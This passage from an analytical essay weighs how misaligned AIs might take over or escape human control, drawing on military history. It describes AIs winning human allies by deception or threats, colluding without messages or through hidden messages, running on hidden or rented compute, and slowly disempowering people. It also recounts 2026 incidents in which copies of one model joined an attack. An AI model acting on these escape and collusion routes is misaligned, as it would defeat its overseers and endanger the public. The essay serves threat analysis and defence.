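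Those agents shared information well but struggled to follow a common plan, even though nobody was trying to divide them. A war would test their cohesion much harder.

The comparison with armies is weakest on attrition. The square law assumes units that destroy other units at a steady rate. If an AI steals a password, persuades a minister or makes money on the stock market, it is hard to say what counts as a unit or how many the other side has lost. A deleted copy of the AI can start again elsewhere, but closing one security hole may stop a thousand copies at once.

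The square-root-of-N threshold therefore can't be used to predict whether an AI would win. Under the square law, an attacker with 1 per cent of the total strength could beat the other 99 per cent one part at a time if the defenders were split into more than 9,801 equal parts. If each of the world's roughly 200 governments counts as one part, the attacker would need almost 7 per cent of the total strength. If each of eight billion people counts as one part, it would need about a thousandth of 1 per cent. These answers differ by a factor of nearly 6,000, and the theory provides no way to determine which count is right.

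The tactic of recruiting allies from a divided opponent applies better to AI. Karnofsky thinks AIs could win human allies through deception, threats or honest promises to treat them well later. Tlaxcala joined Cortés because of its own war with the Aztecs, and an AI might likewise find help most easily where people are already in conflict. Human allies could also desert an AI that seemed to be losing, as many of Cortés's allies did.

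### Would misaligned AIs stay on the same side?

AIs whose aims conflict with people's would probably also have aims that conflict with each other's. Some researchers hope to use these conflicts, for example by having one AI supervise another and rewarding the supervisor for reporting misconduct.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives several reasons why this might fail. Two very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the other by examining its own thinking. Each would know that if it decided to conspire, the other would too, so they could cooperate without exchanging messages. They might also be able to state their aims exactly and jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those aims, so that neither had to trust the other afterwards. Or they might hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

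The post's main argument is that rival AIs might be able to negotiate with each other faster and in more detail than people can with them. It compares them to two rival industrial nations that arrive in the territory of a small tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the nations meet constantly and understand each other well, while the tribe has only occasional, clumsy conversations with either. News of the offer leaks out and becomes a bargaining point between the nations, which eventually make a deal at the tribe's expense even though they still hate each other.

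A reader objected that colonial history mostly went differently, with colonial powers fighting each other all over the world and different peoples allying with different sides. In the reader's view, the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, partly because of their choice of allies. Both accounts are partly true. Rival powers sent a joint force to China during the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, but several of them were at war with each other fourteen years later. Weaker peoples sometimes gained better terms or more time by playing rivals against each other, but they seldom gained lasting independence that way.

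The same reader thought that partly aligned AIs would side with people. The reader also thought that the misaligned AIs would then form an opposing alliance out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. If so, neither side would consist only of AIs or only of people.

Another reader thought engineers could prevent collusion by running AIs as services with no memory. Each AI might handle a request about a hospital patient and, milliseconds later, one about the safety of a building, without knowing who sent either. This would make a conspiracy much harder, but companies also want agents that work on one problem for days, which requires memory. Keeping agents apart can also fail, as it did in July.

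The July agents are limited evidence about rival AIs, because nearly all the agents that joined the attack were copies of a single model. AIs from competing companies might have less in common, and their owners would have good reasons to stop them from inspecting each other. Copies of one widely used model seem more likely to unite than all AIs do.

### Stopping a small minority

A majority with 99 per cent of the world's resources could gain more than 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano noted that people could do this by coordinating to shut down unaligned AIs. But they would have to know which AIs to shut down, and enough people would have to agree to do it. In Taylor's number game, too, the majority takes nearly everything only when its members act together.

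Shutting an AI down may be easier than defeating an army, because an AI needs computers, electricity and people to maintain both. Karnofsky takes this objection seriously and describes how AIs might get around it. They could use money or threats to get people to rent buildings and servers for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. From a safe base they could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more people, until governments were as reluctant to attack them as to attack some small countries.

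He adds that a huge population of AIs might fit in a small space, perhaps underground. His own numbers make this doubtful. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, a million copies would need 10²⁰ operations a second. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs about 10¹⁵, so the copies would need around 100,000 chips, which together use on the order of 100 megawatts. The 300 million copies in his estimate would need 30 million chips. More efficient software and hardware would reduce these numbers, but for now a hidden population would have to be fairly small, and a very large one would have to run in known data centres. AIs hiding inside a company's legitimate work therefore seem a more serious danger than AIs in a secret base.

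AIs would also depend on human workers to make chips and repair power lines until robots could do those jobs. Workers could stop the AIs by refusing to do this work, but only if enough of them refused together. Karnofsky expects that AIs may by then operate many robots and military drones, because people will have found it profitable to let them.

He also considers a world that deliberately runs very few AIs. An AI that escaped in such a world would have little competition for computing power and could quietly multiply by renting servers through a few human helpers. Restricting AI would therefore make a large conspiracy less likely, but could leave people with less help against a single escaped AI.

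People disagree about how much that help would be worth. A reader of Ruthenis's post argued that in the real contest, people and safe AIs would have most of the world's resources and face a few rogue AIs with stolen ones. With enough resources, the safe AIs could win even if they were less capable. They would also be more trustworthy as a group if they came from different developers, because unrelated systems are less likely to fail in the same way or betray their owners together. Someone replied that the most capable AIs will probably all be copies or slightly altered versions of the same system, and that at some point they may all be misaligned.

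So it matters how many independent kinds of advanced AI people rely on. If they rely on only one, a single fault could turn most of their AI systems against them at once, whereas with several, a conspiracy has to spread from one kind to another. When Hugging Face's usual AI tools refused to analyse the attack, its staff could switch to a model from another developer.

### Losing influence without a fight

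People might also lose control without a contest. Writers on AI call this gradual disempowerment, and several readers of Ruthenis's post thought it more likely than a takeover. One expected businesses and political leaders to rely more and more on AI assistants until they used them for every important decision. Economic growth would speed up and life would seem to be going well, but within a few decades AIs would control most of the economy.

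Another reader thought this could happen without any conspiracy. People will want what AI can do for them, and they will accept slightly misaligned systems because perfect ones are unavailable. Each concession may be worth making, but if people lost 1 per cent of their remaining influence every year, half their influence would be gone in 69 years.

A third reader asked why people would not train competing AIs that took nothing for themselves. The reader argued that competition should push an AI's earnings down to the cost of running it, and that governments are unlikely to tolerate powerful agents that their citizens don't control. This reader expected people to take a one-time loss and then use their mostly aligned AIs to improve alignment further. The reply was that every new AI would also be slightly misaligned, and that if AIs gained legal rights, people could no longer simply replace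 them.

The disagreement is mainly about whether alignment improves faster than people hand over control. Military history doesn't help much with this question, because a gradual handover involves no attack to discover and no ally to rescue. People could agree completely and still hand over too much control. Park and Tegmark's model is more useful here than in a war, since it concerns people who lose their jobs to AI at different times. Artists and writers might want support from lawyers, who don't yet feel threatened. If lawyers wait until AI replaces them too, they will have less money and bargaining power to contribute.

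Slow change gives people more time to unite but less reason to. One reader of Ruthenis's post cited researcher Andrew Critch's warning that such change could still end in human extinction. AIs can survive in conditions that people cannot, so an economy run by and for AIs might gradually use up farmland, drinking water or even oxygen.

### Coordination in 2026

Governments and AI companies took some steps towards working together in September 2026. On the 25th, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments used different names for the talks, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

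Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees but is not enforceable in court.

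Under the Trachenberg rules, Napoleon's disunited enemies could act without waiting for orders, but they still needed to hear quickly where he was. A channel between Washington and Beijing could carry that kind of warning, and might also stop either government from mistaking a rogue AI's attack for one by the other. But it would not have helped much in that summer's incidents, because the missing information was inside OpenAI and the people who needed it were at another American company and an Australian government agency.

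The auditors and evaluators might have helped more, because they could have noticed the agents' message boards earlier. Their main job is to keep each company's own AIs under control. A loose coalition would also need rules for what everyone else does when that fails. For example, a company that found unexplained agents in its systems might have to cut them off and warn the major AI developers the same day. Each developer might then have to check whether the agents were its own. Companies could follow such rules without a common commander, although cutting off a system can require sacrifices, much as retreating did for Blücher.

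The allies agreed at Chaumont that none of them would make peace alone. A rogue AI might offer one government a military advantage, or one company a profitable invention, in return for computers and protection. The September accord covers how companies supervise themselves, but it doesn't commit them to refusing such an offer. A promise to refuse would be hard to check, and whoever was losing to a human rival would be most tempted to break it.
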